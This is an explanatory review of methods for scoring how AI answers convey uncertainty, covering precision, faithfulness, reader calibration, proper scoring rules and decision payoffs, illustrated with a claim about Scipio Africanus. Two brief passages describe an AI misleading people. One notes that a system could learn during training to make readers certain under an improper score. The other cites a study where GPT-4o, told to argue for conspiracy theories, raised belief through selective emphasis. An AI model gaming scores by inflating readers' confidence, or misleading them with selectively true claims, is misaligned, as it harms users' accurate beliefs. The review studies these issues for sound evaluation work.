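# Judging how AI answers present uncertainty by the accuracy of readers' beliefs

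## Two ways to score an uncertain answer

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, write answers that mix true and false claims, often in the same assured tone. Most researchers who evaluate these answers score the text, either by counting how many of its claims are true or by checking whether its wording fits the model's own level of confidence. A smaller body of work measures how well people's beliefs and decisions fit the facts after they read an answer. The two methods can rank two answers differently when the answers contain doubtful claims.

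Suppose someone asks a model about Scipio Africanus and gets this:

> Scipio Africanus, born in 236 BCE, was a Roman general and statesman who rose to prominence during the Second Punic War. He captured New Carthage in 209 BCE and defeated Hannibal at Zama in 202 BCE. He served twice as consul. He withdrew from politics late in life and died in Rome in 183 BCE.

Nine of these ten claims are fine. The last is doubtful because the usual account is that Scipio died at his estate in Liternum, on the coast of Campania. A system with some reason to doubt the claim can state it plainly, leave it out (an omission), word it less confidently (a hedge), or visibly mark the passage (a flag).

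| Presentation | How the answer ends | Factual precision | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated plainly | "he died in 183 BCE, in Rome" | 90% | 0.95 |
| Left out | "he died in 183 BCE" | 100% | 1.00 |
| Hedged | "he died in 183 BCE, possibly in Rome" | 90% | 1.00 |
| Flagged | "he died in 183 BCE, in Rome", with "in Rome" highlighted as low-confidence | 90% | 0.95 |

The right-hand columns give two text scores, which can be calculated from the answer without any readers. Both scores assume that the model is sure of the other nine claims and gives Rome a 50% chance.

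### Factual precision and faithfulness

Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that are true. The usual way to measure it comes from FActScore, a 2023 method. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper on training language models, also uses Scipio to illustrate it. The model is asked what it knows about him. A second model splits the reply into single facts (he was a general, he was a statesman), typically 5 to 25 of them, then checks each against the Wikipedia article and labels it supported, contradicted or inconclusive. The score is the number of supported facts divided by the number of all facts. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) recounts that the original way of splitting text suited only biographies, and that a later method, VeriScore, extended it to other subjects and skipped claims that nobody could verify.

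An answer scores best on this measure by omitting the bad claim, which raises precision to 100% but teaches the reader nothing extra. An answer consisting of one safe sentence would score just as well. Researchers have added companion scores to address this problem. *Beyond Precision* (2026) also measures factual recall, the share of relevant facts that the answer covers, and *Factuality on Demand* (2026) counts the facts in the answer, right or wrong. Hedges are harder to score. The table assumes that the splitting model drops the word "possibly". If it keeps the word, the checker has no obvious way to decide whether "possibly in Rome" is false.

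Faithfulness sets truth aside and compares the confidence that the wording expresses with the model's own. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the standard definition. Researchers put the same question to the model many times and count how often the new answers contradict the original claim. If five out of ten fresh answers have Scipio dying somewhere else, the model's confidence in Rome is 0.5. A judge model then estimates how probable a reader would think the claim, going by the wording alone. This second number is the claim's decisiveness, and the score for an answer is

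faithfulness = 1 − the average, over all claims, of |decisiveness − confidence|.

An unhedged "in Rome" has a decisiveness of about 1, so the gap is 0.5, which lowers the answer's score by 0.05 when averaged over all ten claims. Adding "possibly" closes the gap. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) uses a conversion table, based on studies of how people interpret such words, that places "possible" between 0.4 and 0.55, "likely" between 0.55 and 0.7, and "very likely" between 0.8 and 0.9. Omitting the claim again earns full marks, because no doubtful claim remains to be expressed unfaithfully. The flagged version scores no better than the plain one if the judge sees only the words.

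To score a whole model, researchers group its answers by confidence and give each group equal weight. Otherwise, a model that is nearly always confident would score well just by wording every answer decisively. With equal weights, a model that never hedges gets 0.5. Its decisiveness is always 1, so its faithfulness on each answer equals its confidence, and confidence spread evenly from 0 to 1 averages 0.5. The useful part of the scale therefore starts at 0.5, the score a model gets when its wording has no relation to its confidence.

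Leading models score not far above that. Yona and colleagues put them at 0.5 to 0.7. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (June 2026), Liu, Caciularu and colleagues used a refined version of the score and reported averages over ten datasets of 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.66 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.61 for GPT-5. Those figures are slightly inflated because all three models had a prompt designed to bring out faithful hedging. Newer models have appeared since. Three small open models that Eikema and colleagues tested with an ordinary prompt scored only 0.52 or 0.53. The skill seems trainable, since Liu and colleagues raised two 8-billion-parameter models to between 0.82 and 0.84.

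Nobody can observe a model's confidence directly, so measurements of it are open to question. Resampling works only if the variation between answers reflects real doubt and not just the randomness of the sampling procedure. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) says researchers usually leave this assumption unstated. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) tried three estimators on the same stretches of model reasoning. For one model, QwQ-32B, on a very hard exam, average confidence was 0.82 when estimated from the model's internal states, 0.61 from its word probabilities and 0.70 from resampling, but the model got only 11% of the questions right. Wording faithful to any of those estimates would probably have sounded much more confident than the model's accuracy justified.

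### Precise texts that mislead, and hedges that fail

An answer can pass a fact-check and still leave a false impression. *RCMN* (2026), a study of influential public messages, defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence warrants, whether or not its individual statements are true. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) points out that even a logically valid statement can mislead in this way. "Scipio died in Liternum" implies "Scipio died in Liternum or in Rome", but anyone who reads the second sentence will think he may have died in Rome.

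The order of true statements matters too. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, shuffled the events in 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes and had a model write each shuffled sequence as a smooth story. In their illustration, Mike is violent, and Amy then leaves him and goes out with John. If the outing comes first, it appears to have provoked the violence. FActScore, which checks facts one at a time, did no better than chance at telling the unshuffled summaries from the shuffled ones. The best evaluator they tried, a model that compared whole texts, wasn't much better. Given one unshuffled and one shuffled text, it would score the unshuffled one higher about 64% of the time. Human annotators agreed that nearly all the shuffled texts they checked had changed meaning, but the researchers didn't measure what readers came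 to believe.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) measured how conversations with an AI changed people's beliefs. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and then talked to GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue for or against the theory. In one experiment, it was also told to use only accurate arguments. An automated fact-check rated 5.9% of its claims in favour of the theories as clearly false. When it argued for the theories, belief still rose by 4.55 points on average, although about nine in ten of the theories were false. The researchers attribute this to selective emphasis and missing context, and distinguish the "local" truth of each claim from the "global" truth of the conclusion.

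Precision still matters. Without the accuracy instruction, 22.8% of the claims were false and belief rose by 11.9 points, so the instruction removed well over half of the damage. The experiment establishes that mostly accurate text can mislead people. It provides little evidence about how often ordinary answers do, because the model was instructed to persuade.

Readers may not infer the model's actual confidence from a hedge. This is partly because a model can use the same hedge at different levels of confidence, so even a careful user can't simply learn what each one means. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, calculated the confidence behind each hedge for 13 models on 11 datasets. Someone who learned how confident GPT-5 was when it used each hedge on one dataset would misjudge its confidence by 0.11 on average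 on further questions from that dataset, and by 0.26 on a different one.

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of corrections, provides the closest evidence of people misreading answers. Researchers showed 300 crowdworkers a series of false statements, each with a model's reply to a student who had repeated the statement while asking for study resources. Participants rated the statement's accuracy before and after reading the reply. English speakers rated the statement inaccurate in only 28.7% of final ratings when the reply corrected it indirectly, with softening or hedging, compared with 46.7% when the correction was explicit. German speakers showed a similar pattern, but Chinese speakers did not, and each group was small because the 300 people were spread over three languages and four kinds of reply. A hedged correction also differs from a hedged claim. Still, a text score based only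 on whether the model pushed back would have counted every indirect reply as a success. Replies to requests for study resources averaged about 47 lines, with the correction in only two or three, so many participants may never have noticed it.

### Reader scores

A reader score, like that experiment, tests someone who has just read the answer. It can measure a belief, such as the probability you now give to Scipio having died in Rome. It can measure a decision, such as whether you would put Rome in an essay or look it up first. Or it can measure comprehension, which is whether you can say which part of the answer was doubtful and how doubtful it was. These measures can give different results, because a student might understand the flag and still copy the claim.

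Beliefs held as probabilities can be good in two ways. Calibration means that confidence matches frequency, so about 90% of the claims a reader holds with 90% confidence turn out true. Discrimination means that true claims get more confidence than false ones. Yona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a system that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The system is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help readers tell which answers to trust.

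The same goes for readers. Someone who gives each of the ten claims about Scipio a 90% chance is perfectly calibrated on that answer and has no idea that Rome is the one to check. Another reader might be 99% sure of the nine true claims and 95% sure of Rome. That is flawless discrimination, but at 95% hardly anyone would bother to look it up. Readers need discrimination to know where to direct their doubt, and calibration to know whether the doubt is large enough to act on. (Expected calibration error, AUC and the Brier score put numbers on these qualities.)

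Discrimination seems harder to achieve than calibration. Yona and colleagues simulated a model with nearly perfect calibration and a 25% error rate, in which a correct answer had a 71% chance of getting higher confidence than an incorrect one. That is at the low end of the 70–85% they found in published results. Reducing the error rate to 5% by withholding the least confident answers meant withholding 52% of the correct ones.

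*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) shows how hedges affect decisions when people judge an AI partner's contributions turn by turn. When the experimenters hedged exactly the turns where the AI was wrong, acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of correct turns barely moved. They then placed hedges according to the system's own uncertainty. Of the 42 hedged turns, 29 were wrong and 13 were right. Acceptance of the 13 correct turns dropped from 87% to 49%, while acceptance of the wrong ones dropped from 57% to 41%, a difference small enough to be chance. People responded to the hedges in both cases, but the benefit depended on which turns were hedged.

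Comprehension has been studied least. The closest work is *U-Lens* (2026), a study of how people handle doubtful passages in long AI answers. Participants marked the passages they found uncertain, but they hesitated over how much text to mark, and one could not tell whether they were uncertain about a historical passage at all. Participants also relied on their own knowledge, their reading habits and their prior ideas about where AI models go wrong. This is a difficulty for reader scores in general, because a historian and a schoolchild will form different beliefs from the same paragraph about Scipio. A reader score therefore depends on both the answer and the audience, whereas a text score depends only on the answer.

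Four kinds of evidence bear on whether reader scores are worth that trouble. Theoretical work covers which scores favour honest probabilities and how much a piece of information is worth to someone making a decision. Researchers in risk communication tested real audiences well before chatbots existed, though not on AI answers. Simulated readers, which are language models used to predict what a person would believe after reading a text, are inexpensive enough to use in training, but their value depends on how closely they match people. Experiments with people don't depend on that match, but they are slow, and the models they test are often out of date by the time the results appear.

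## Scoring the probabilities readers hold after reading

Beliefs are easiest to score when readers state them as probabilities. For example, someone reads an answer and then gives the probability that Scipio died in Rome, and the researcher compares that number with the truth. Meteorologists worked out much of the mathematics decades ago for weather forecasts, and it applies here almost unchanged. Unlike a forecaster, who is scored on her own probability, an AI answer is scored on the probability a reader gives after reading it.

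### The reader as a function

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, describe reading as a function f. A model writes a text z in response to a user's query, and the user later faces a question x that the text bears on. The user's forecast, f(x, z), gives a probability for every possible answer. In their example, a doctor reads a clinical note written by a model and asks, "What is the correct diagnosis?" The doctor's forecast might be 20% for condition A and 80% for condition B. If the question is only whether a single claim is true, the forecast can be a single probability r that it is.

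Band and colleagues call a model "linguistically calibrated" if readers make calibrated forecasts from its texts, and they trained a model towards this goal. Under this definition, a text full of "probably" might be well calibrated for a reader who takes the word to mean 70% but badly calibrated for one who takes it to mean 50%.

The function also separates the question from the query. A user who asked for a paragraph about Scipio may later want to know where he died, and can be worse off if the paragraph left that out.

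### Proper scoring rules

Write y = 1 if the claim is true and y = 0 if it is false. The two usual scores for a belief r are

Brier score = (r − y)²

log score = −ln(r) if the claim is true, and −ln(1 − r) if it is false.

Lower is better for both. A reader who gives Rome a 70% chance gets a Brier score of 0.09 if Scipio did die there and 0.49 if he didn't. (Brier's original version adds up the squares over all the possible answers, which doubles these figures.)

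Both scores are strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score proper if a forecaster can never expect to do better by reporting something other than her real belief, and strictly proper if any other report does worse. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If the claim has a probability p of being true, then

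expected Brier score = p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term is out of the reader's hands. The other term is zero only when r equals p.

People reading about Scipio have no reason to game a score, but the system's developers might, or the system might learn to during training. Suppose the developers rate answers by the average probability that readers give to the truth, with higher being better. If a claim has a 60% chance of being true and readers give it probability r, the expected rating is 0.6r + 0.4(1 − r), or 0.4 + 0.2r, which is highest when r is 1. The system scores 0.52 on average if readers believe the claim with probability 0.60, and 0.60 if they are certain of it, so its best strategy is to make everyone certain. Gneiting and Raftery describe this "linear score" as intuitively appealing but not proper.

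Quiz marks have a milder form of the same problem. Anyone who gives the claim a probability above 0.5 will answer "true" and be right 60% of the time, so beliefs of 0.60 and 0.95 get the same mark. *KnowledgeGain* (Soós, Jiang and Wu, 2026) uses marks of this kind to evaluate science news. Readers answer six questions before and after reading an article, and the score is the rise in the share they get right. Each question has an "I do not know" option, which counts as incorrect. An article that leaves readers rightly unsure therefore scores no higher than one that leaves them wrong, and a reader who wanted a good mark would guess. The study records "I do not know" and wrong answers separately, so someone could compute a finer score from the same data.

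The Brier and log scores differ most near certainty. A reader who gives a false claim a probability of 0.99 gets a Brier score of 0.98 and a log score of 4.6. At 0.9999, the Brier score barely changes but the log score doubles, and at 1 the log score is infinite. Band and colleagues trained on the log score but evaluated with a different score, because readers sometimes give the true answer a probability of zero, and one such case makes the average log score infinite.

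### A ten-claim example

Suppose a new answer has ten claims, and the model's confidence is 0.95 in eight of them and 0.60 in the other two. We assume for now that these confidences are accurate. If the answer states all ten claims without hedging, its expected precision is (8 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.60) / 10 = 0.88. Deleting the two doubtful claims raises that to 0.95.

Suppose readers give one of the doubtful claims a probability of 0.30 before reading the answer (their prior). If the answer leaves the claim out, they stay at 0.30. If it states the claim plainly, they move to 0.95, because it sounds like all the others. A hedge such as "probably" moves them to 0.70, and an explicit "60% likely" moves them to 0.60. These four numbers are invented but plausible.

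| Presentation of the doubtful claims | Reader's belief | (r − 0.60)² | Expected Brier score per doubtful claim | Precision of the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated plainly | 0.95 | 0.1225 | 0.3625 | 0.88 |
| Left out | 0.30 | 0.0900 | 0.3300 | 0.95 |
| Hedged | 0.70 | 0.0100 | 0.2500 | 0.88 |
| Number given | 0.60 | 0 | 0.2400 | 0.88 |

The expected Brier score is the third column plus 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4). No presentation can remove that 0.24, because the model's information is limited. As before, the precision figures are for a fact-checker who ignores hedges. Deletion has the best precision, and the other three options tie. Giving the number has the best reader score, the hedge is nearly as good, and deletion is well behind.

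Deletion still scores better than the plain statement here, so a developer who could choose only between the two would be right to delete. The plain statement leaves readers with a worse score than if they had read nothing, since their prior would have scored 0.33.

The effect of deleting the claim depends on the reader's prior. If readers already gave the claim a probability of 0.60, deleting it scores 0.24, the same as giving the number. The hedge scores slightly worse because it moves them up to 0.70. For a reader with a prior of 0.10, deletion scores 0.49, much worse than the 0.3625 from stating the claim flatly. The two score the same at a prior of 0.25, which is as far below 0.60 as the flat statement would push the reader above it.

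The result also depends on how readers interpret the hedge. If they read "probably" as 0.30, the hedge scores 0.33 and is no better than deletion. But any reading between 0.30 and 0.90 scores better than deletion for these readers, so a hedge doesn't need to be precise to be useful.

The model's own probability might also be wrong. For example, only 30% of the claims it holds at 0.60 might be true, which is the kind of overconfidence that Gani and colleagues measured on hard questions. Readers who accept the stated 0.60 then score 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.30, while readers who never see the claim score 0.21, so deleting the claim gives the better score. A faithfulness measure would still give the stated number full marks. A reader score counts the error because it compares beliefs with what is true.

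The log score ranks the four presentations in the same order, at 1.23, 0.87, 0.70 and 0.67, but now the plain statement is far behind the rest. Proper scores don't always agree, though. For a reader with a prior of 0.20, deletion has a worse expected Brier score than the plain statement (0.40 against 0.3625) but a better log score (1.05 against 1.23). Every proper score ranks the accurate belief first, but the ranking of inaccurate beliefs depends on how much weight the score gives to decisions where one kind of error is much worse than the other.

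### Why calibration error is not enough

Many evaluations report expected calibration error instead. To compute it, researchers sort judgments into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its claims that are true:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of all judgments in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

Its companion, AUC, looks only at order. It takes every pair made up of one true claim and one false claim and counts how often the reader gave the true one more confidence, with ties usually counting as half:

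AUC = share of true–false pairs in which the true claim has the higher confidence.

A third tool splits the Brier score itself into parts. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives the version that meteorologists use:

average Brier score = calibration term − resolution + uncertainty.

The calibration term is the average squared gap between each belief and the share of true claims among those held at that belief. Resolution is the average squared gap between those shares and the overall share of true claims, so it is large when the share of true claims varies widely across the reader's levels of belief. Uncertainty is the overall share of true claims multiplied by the share of false ones, and depends only on the questions. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that every proper score splits in a similar way.

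The ten-claim answer shows how these measures work if we extend the example to many similar answers. Readers would assign a probability of 0.95 to each of the eight solid claims and the same probabilities as before to the doubtful ones. One additional reader, who has learned that the system is right 88% of the time, would assign 0.88 to every claim.

| Reader | Belief in the eight / the two | ECE | AUC | Calibration term | Resolution | Average Brier score |
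|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reports the average | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.1056 |
| Doubtful claims stated plainly | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.0049 | 0 | 0.1105 |
| Doubtful claims left out | 0.95 / 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.0180 | 0.0196 | 0.1040 |
| Doubtful claims hedged | 0.95 / 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.0020 | 0.0196 | 0.0880 |
| Number given | 0.95 / 0.60 | 0 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.0196 | 0.0860 |

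The person who always reports the average scores better on ECE than even the reader of the hedged answer, who knows much more. The Brier score correctly ranks the reader of the hedged answer higher.

A reader who always gives the average accuracy as their confidence can get a low ECE, which is a well-known problem with the measure. For this reason, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) and *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) both report AUC next to ECE. Band and colleagues use ECE as their main measure of readers' calibration, but they also plot accuracy against confidence to check that their readers' beliefs are spread out. On such a plot, a reader who always gives the average appears as a single dot.

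It happens in milder forms with real data. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three signals of a model's confidence, from its words, behaviour and internal states. Their ECEs were too close to tell apart (0.036, 0.043 and 0.037), but the behavioural signal had more than double the resolution of the verbal one. Someone choosing between them on ECE alone would have had no reason to pick the most informative signal. The comparison isn't exact, because the three signals covered somewhat different sets of questions.

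AUC can't replace ECE, because it depends only on how readers rank the claims and ignores calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that adding the same amount to every confidence leaves AUC unchanged. In the table, AUC is 0.77 for omission, hedging and the exact number. Readers in the omission case learned nothing from the text about the two claims, and they rank them correctly only because their prior happened to be below 0.95.

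Statistical correction can fix a forecast's calibration but can't improve its resolution, as the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert explain. If a model's 90% claims come true 70% of the time, the developer can print 70% instead. But relabelling can't separate reliable claims from unreliable ones if the model expresses the same confidence in both. Correcting readers' calibration is less direct, because a developer can adjust their beliefs only by changing what they read.

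ECE can also give a better-informed reader a worse score, which matters for small experiments. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) show that replacing a set of forecasts with their average never worsens the score on the calibration measures then in use, and often improves it. For example, if the true probabilities of a set of claims are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, a reader who knew each one exactly would report a different number every time. Each number would then have its own bin, where the share of true claims can only be 0 or 1, so the measured ECE would be at least 1/3. A reader who always said 0.5 would have an ECE close to zero once there were enough claims.

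Wider bins reduce this problem but don't remove it. With 20 bins, chance alone produces roughly four or five times as much error as it would with a single bin, so people with finely graded beliefs look worse than people with crude ones. The number of bins can even change who ranks higher. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, used both 5 bins and 2,000 bins to evaluate versions of an image classifier, and the relation between measured calibration error and predictive quality reversed between the two.

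Both papers propose replacements that don't reward misreporting. Hartline and colleagues' version cuts the scale from 0 to 1 in two, adds up the differences between forecasts and outcomes on each side, squares the two totals, and averages over all possible cuts. This removes the penalty for being informative but adds little reward for it, because as the sample grows, any sound calibration measure goes to zero for every calibrated reader, including the person who always says 0.88.

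In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), each participant judged 40 answers, too few to compute an ECE for each person, so the researchers pooled everyone's judgments. Pooling lets one person's overconfidence cancel another's caution. They could compute AUC for each participant, and it averaged about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own confidence in the same answers.

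For these reasons, a proper score is the safer headline figure, with its two parts reported alongside. But a raw Brier score is hard to interpret. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) uses the example of fair coin flips, where the correct forecast of 1/2 scores 0.25 on every flip. A score of 0.24 may be the best possible on a doubtful claim, while 0.10 may be poor on an easy one. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of situations.

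### Questions, priors and weights

The evaluator therefore has to choose the set of questions, and this choice can make the score reward deleting claims. In the ten-claim example, readers of the shortened answer average 0.104 over all ten claims, worse than the 0.086 for readers who got all ten with honestly stated probabilities. If the test covers only the claims that appear in the text, readers of the shortened answer are tested on eight claims and average 0.0475, which is better than 0.086. Deletion improves the score here for the same reason that it improves precision, which is that the deleted claims are not counted.

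Taking the questions from a source other than the answer avoids this problem. Soós and colleagues generate their six questions from the abstract of the scientific paper, before anyone evaluates the article about it. Four ask for stated facts and two require an inference. Band and colleagues start from trivia questions with known answers and turn each one into a request for a paragraph on its topic, so the test question exists before the text does. For biographies, however, they scored the claims each text contained. To their surprise, a model they had trained to express confidence scored as more accurate than one trained purely for factuality. They attributed this to vaguer claims, which are easier to get right. Vagueness would have helped much less if they had used a fixed list of questions about each person.

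Fixed lists of questions also have drawbacks. Soós and colleagues replace any question that has several plausible answers or rests on assumptions. This makes marking reliable, but the test then measures whether an article passes on what is in the abstract, and leaves little room to check whether readers are suitably unsure after reading. Asking the same questions before and after reading may also alert people to what they should look for. For example, someone who could not say where Scipio died will probably notice the sentence about it.

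The prior matters most for omissions, and researchers have handled it in different ways. Soós and colleagues measure it by giving readers the test before they read. They also report the gain as a share of the possible gain, because readers who already know a lot have little left to gain. On this measure, a rise from 20% to 60% and a rise from 80% to 90% both count as 0.5.

Band and colleagues were interested in people who rely heavily on the model, so they told readers to ignore their prior knowledge. The automated reader they used in training assigns zero probability to any answer the text doesn't mention. In the ten-claim example, a prior of zero would raise the penalty for deletion from 0.33 to 0.60, far above the penalty for the plain statement. A zero prior suits a user who has no other information, but it exaggerates the harm of omission for anyone else.

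Wu and Hartline (2024), in *ElicitationGPT*, estimate the prior from data when scoring students' reviews of each other's homework. A language model lists the points that instructors make about an assignment, then records whether each student's review agrees with each point, disagrees or is silent. A student who is silent or says "I don't know" is scored as if they had reported the prior, which is how often the instructors' reviews for that assignment agreed with the point. This treats omission much as the ten-claim example does, but the method needs a set of similar cases, which may not exist for a one-off question about a Roman general.

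A prior that is too weak makes any answer look more useful than it is. Siegert illustrates this with forecasts of European summer temperatures. Their measured resolution was 0.079 degrees when he compared them with the long-run average, but only 0.043 degrees when he compared the same forecasts with a simple forecast based on the previous summer. For an AI answer, the corresponding baseline is what the reader would have believed without it, perhaps after a quick search.

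Readers also have different priors, so a test that averages those priors into a single typical reader will tend to understate how much omissions hurt accuracy. If half the audience starts at 0.30 and half at 0.60, leaving out the doubtful claim gives an average Brier score of 0.285. A single reader at the midpoint of 0.45 would score 0.2625.

A reader score also depends on how much each claim counts. A plain average gives a general's middle name the same weight as his greatest victory. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) shows that when precision is calculated this way, an answer that gets the key fact wrong scores badly at first but recovers as it gets longer, because correct minor claims raise the average. A reader score with equal weights would have the same weakness.

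*Beyond Precision* weights facts by their relevance and salience. *MAD-Fact* (2025) collects answers to the same question from several models and gives more weight to claims that more of them make. But a claim that only one model makes is often the doubtful one, so this method may give the least weight to the claims readers most need to be warned about. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead fits the weights to grades that instructors gave. This doesn't encourage anyone to misreport, because a weighted average of proper scores is still proper. The method allows in principle for hedges, reading "likely correct" as 70%, but the reviews in the paper's data either stated a point flatly or didn't mention it, so the method has not been tested on hedged text.

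The weight given to each claim can matter as much as the wording. In the ten-claim example, giving the number for the two doubtful claims instead of deleting them improves the average Brier score by only 0.018, because the other eight claims are the same either way. If the user asked about those two claims in particular, and they together carry half the weight, the improvement is 0.045. Setting that weight requires knowing what the reader wants the information for, and none of these methods collects that.

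## Scoring the decisions readers make

A payoff describes what someone wants information for. It sets out the actions open to them and what each action is worth if the claim is true and if it is false. Take one of the doubtful claims in the ten-claim answer, which has a 0.60 chance of being true, and suppose a student is deciding whether to use it in an essay. Using it gains 1 mark if it is true and loses 2 if it is false, and leaving it out changes nothing. If she believes the claim with probability r, she expects to gain

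r − 2(1 − r) = 3r − 2

marks by using it, so she should use it only if r is above 2/3.

The claim has a 0.60 chance of being true, so using it loses 0.2 marks on average (0.6 − 0.8). The plain statement and the hedge both raise her confidence above the 2/3 threshold, so she uses the claim and takes that average loss. Omission and the exact number leave her below the threshold, so she loses nothing. If a false claim lost only 1 mark, the threshold would be 0.5 and using the claim would gain 0.2 marks on average. Only omission would then leave her worse off, because she would miss that gain.

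| Presentation | Student's belief | Average marks if an error costs 2 | Average marks if an error costs 1 | Thresholds at which she decides wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated plainly | 0.95 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.60 to 0.95 |
| Left out | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 to 0.60 |
| Hedged | 0.70 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.60 to 0.70 |
| Number given | 0.60 | 0 | 0.2 | none |

In general, if a reader gains g by acting when the claim is true and loses l by acting when it is false, the threshold for acting is l / (g + l). A mistaken belief does harm only if it puts the reader on the wrong side of the threshold. When the threshold is 2/3, believing the claim with probability 0.70 does as much harm as believing it with probability 0.95, although 0.70 is much closer to the truth.

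### The Brier score as an average over decisions

The Brier score and these payoffs are closely related. Scale the stakes so that they add up to 1, which means that acting gains 1 − t if the claim is true and loses t if it is false, where t is the threshold. A reader on the wrong side of t then loses, on average, the distance between t and the true probability. Someone who believes 0.95 goes wrong at every threshold from 0.60 to 0.95, and her loss rises steadily from 0 to 0.35 over that range. Plotted on a graph, the losses form a triangle with an area of 0.35² / 2, or about 0.061. That is half of the 0.1225 that the plain statement added to the Brier score. For any belief r and true probability p,

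average loss over evenly spread thresholds = (r − p)² / 2.

Schervish's *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989) proved that every proper score is a weighted average of losses like these. Scores differ only in the weights. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score weights a threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), as *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) sets out. That weight is 4 at a threshold of 0.5 and about 21 at 0.95. The two scores disagreed earlier about the reader with a prior of 0.20 because the plain statement causes errors at thresholds as high as 0.95, which the log score counts heavily.

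The philosopher Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, concludes that the right score for a belief depends on the decisions its holder expects to face. Someone who thinks rain is 30% likely might have to decide about an umbrella, a drive or a bet. A proper score averages over such decisions, so an evaluator who knows something about them can adjust their weights. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) does this for medical risk predictions, and *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses two parameters to move the weight towards low or high thresholds. The score stays proper in both cases. AUC also has built-in weights. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) recounts a result by the statistician David Hand that, for a calibrated classifier, AUC amounts to averaging over a spread of relative weights for the two kinds of error,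 and the paper calls that spread undesirable.

The theorem also lets researchers score beliefs without asking for probabilities. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) shows that the loss at a threshold can be computed from a single yes-or-no answer at that threshold. The paper is about classifiers, but the method would also work for readers. A researcher could pick a threshold t at random and ask whether the reader would take a bet that wins 1 − t if the claim is true and loses t if it is false. Twice the average loss estimates the Brier score. Each answer carries less information than a stated probability, so the researcher would need more answers.

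Meteorologists have long separated a forecast's accuracy from its usefulness. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three kinds of goodness. Consistency is agreement between the forecast and the forecaster's own judgement, which is roughly what faithfulness measures in an AI answer. Quality is agreement between forecasts and what happened, and value is the benefit to people who use the forecasts. Murphy warned that value may not rise steadily with quality. In the example of the student's essay, the hedge has a better expected Brier score than omission (0.25 against 0.33), but at a threshold of 2/3 the hedge loses her 0.2 marks and omission loses her none.

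### What an ideal reader could gain

A reader's average payoff means little without something to compare it with. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use an imaginary decision-maker who always draws the right conclusion and takes the best action. The rational-agent baseline is what this person would earn knowing only how often claims of this kind are true. The benchmark is what they would earn after also seeing the signal, such as a hedge or a flag, and knowing what it implies. The difference is the most that anyone can gain from the signal:

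value of information = benchmark − baseline.

Suppose a mark on each claim in the ten-claim answer shows whether its chance of being true is 0.95 or 0.60. The baseline reader knows only that 88% of claims are true. A reader gains 1 by acting on a true claim and loses a varying amount by acting on a false one.

| Cost of a false claim | Threshold | Baseline per claim | Benchmark per claim | Value of the marks |
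|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If an error loses as much as a success gains, the marks don't help an ideal reader, because she would use all ten claims anyway. If an error loses nine times as much as a success gains, she can't safely use any claim without the marks, but she can use eight with them. An experiment that rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones equally could therefore find no benefit from marks that every participant understood perfectly.

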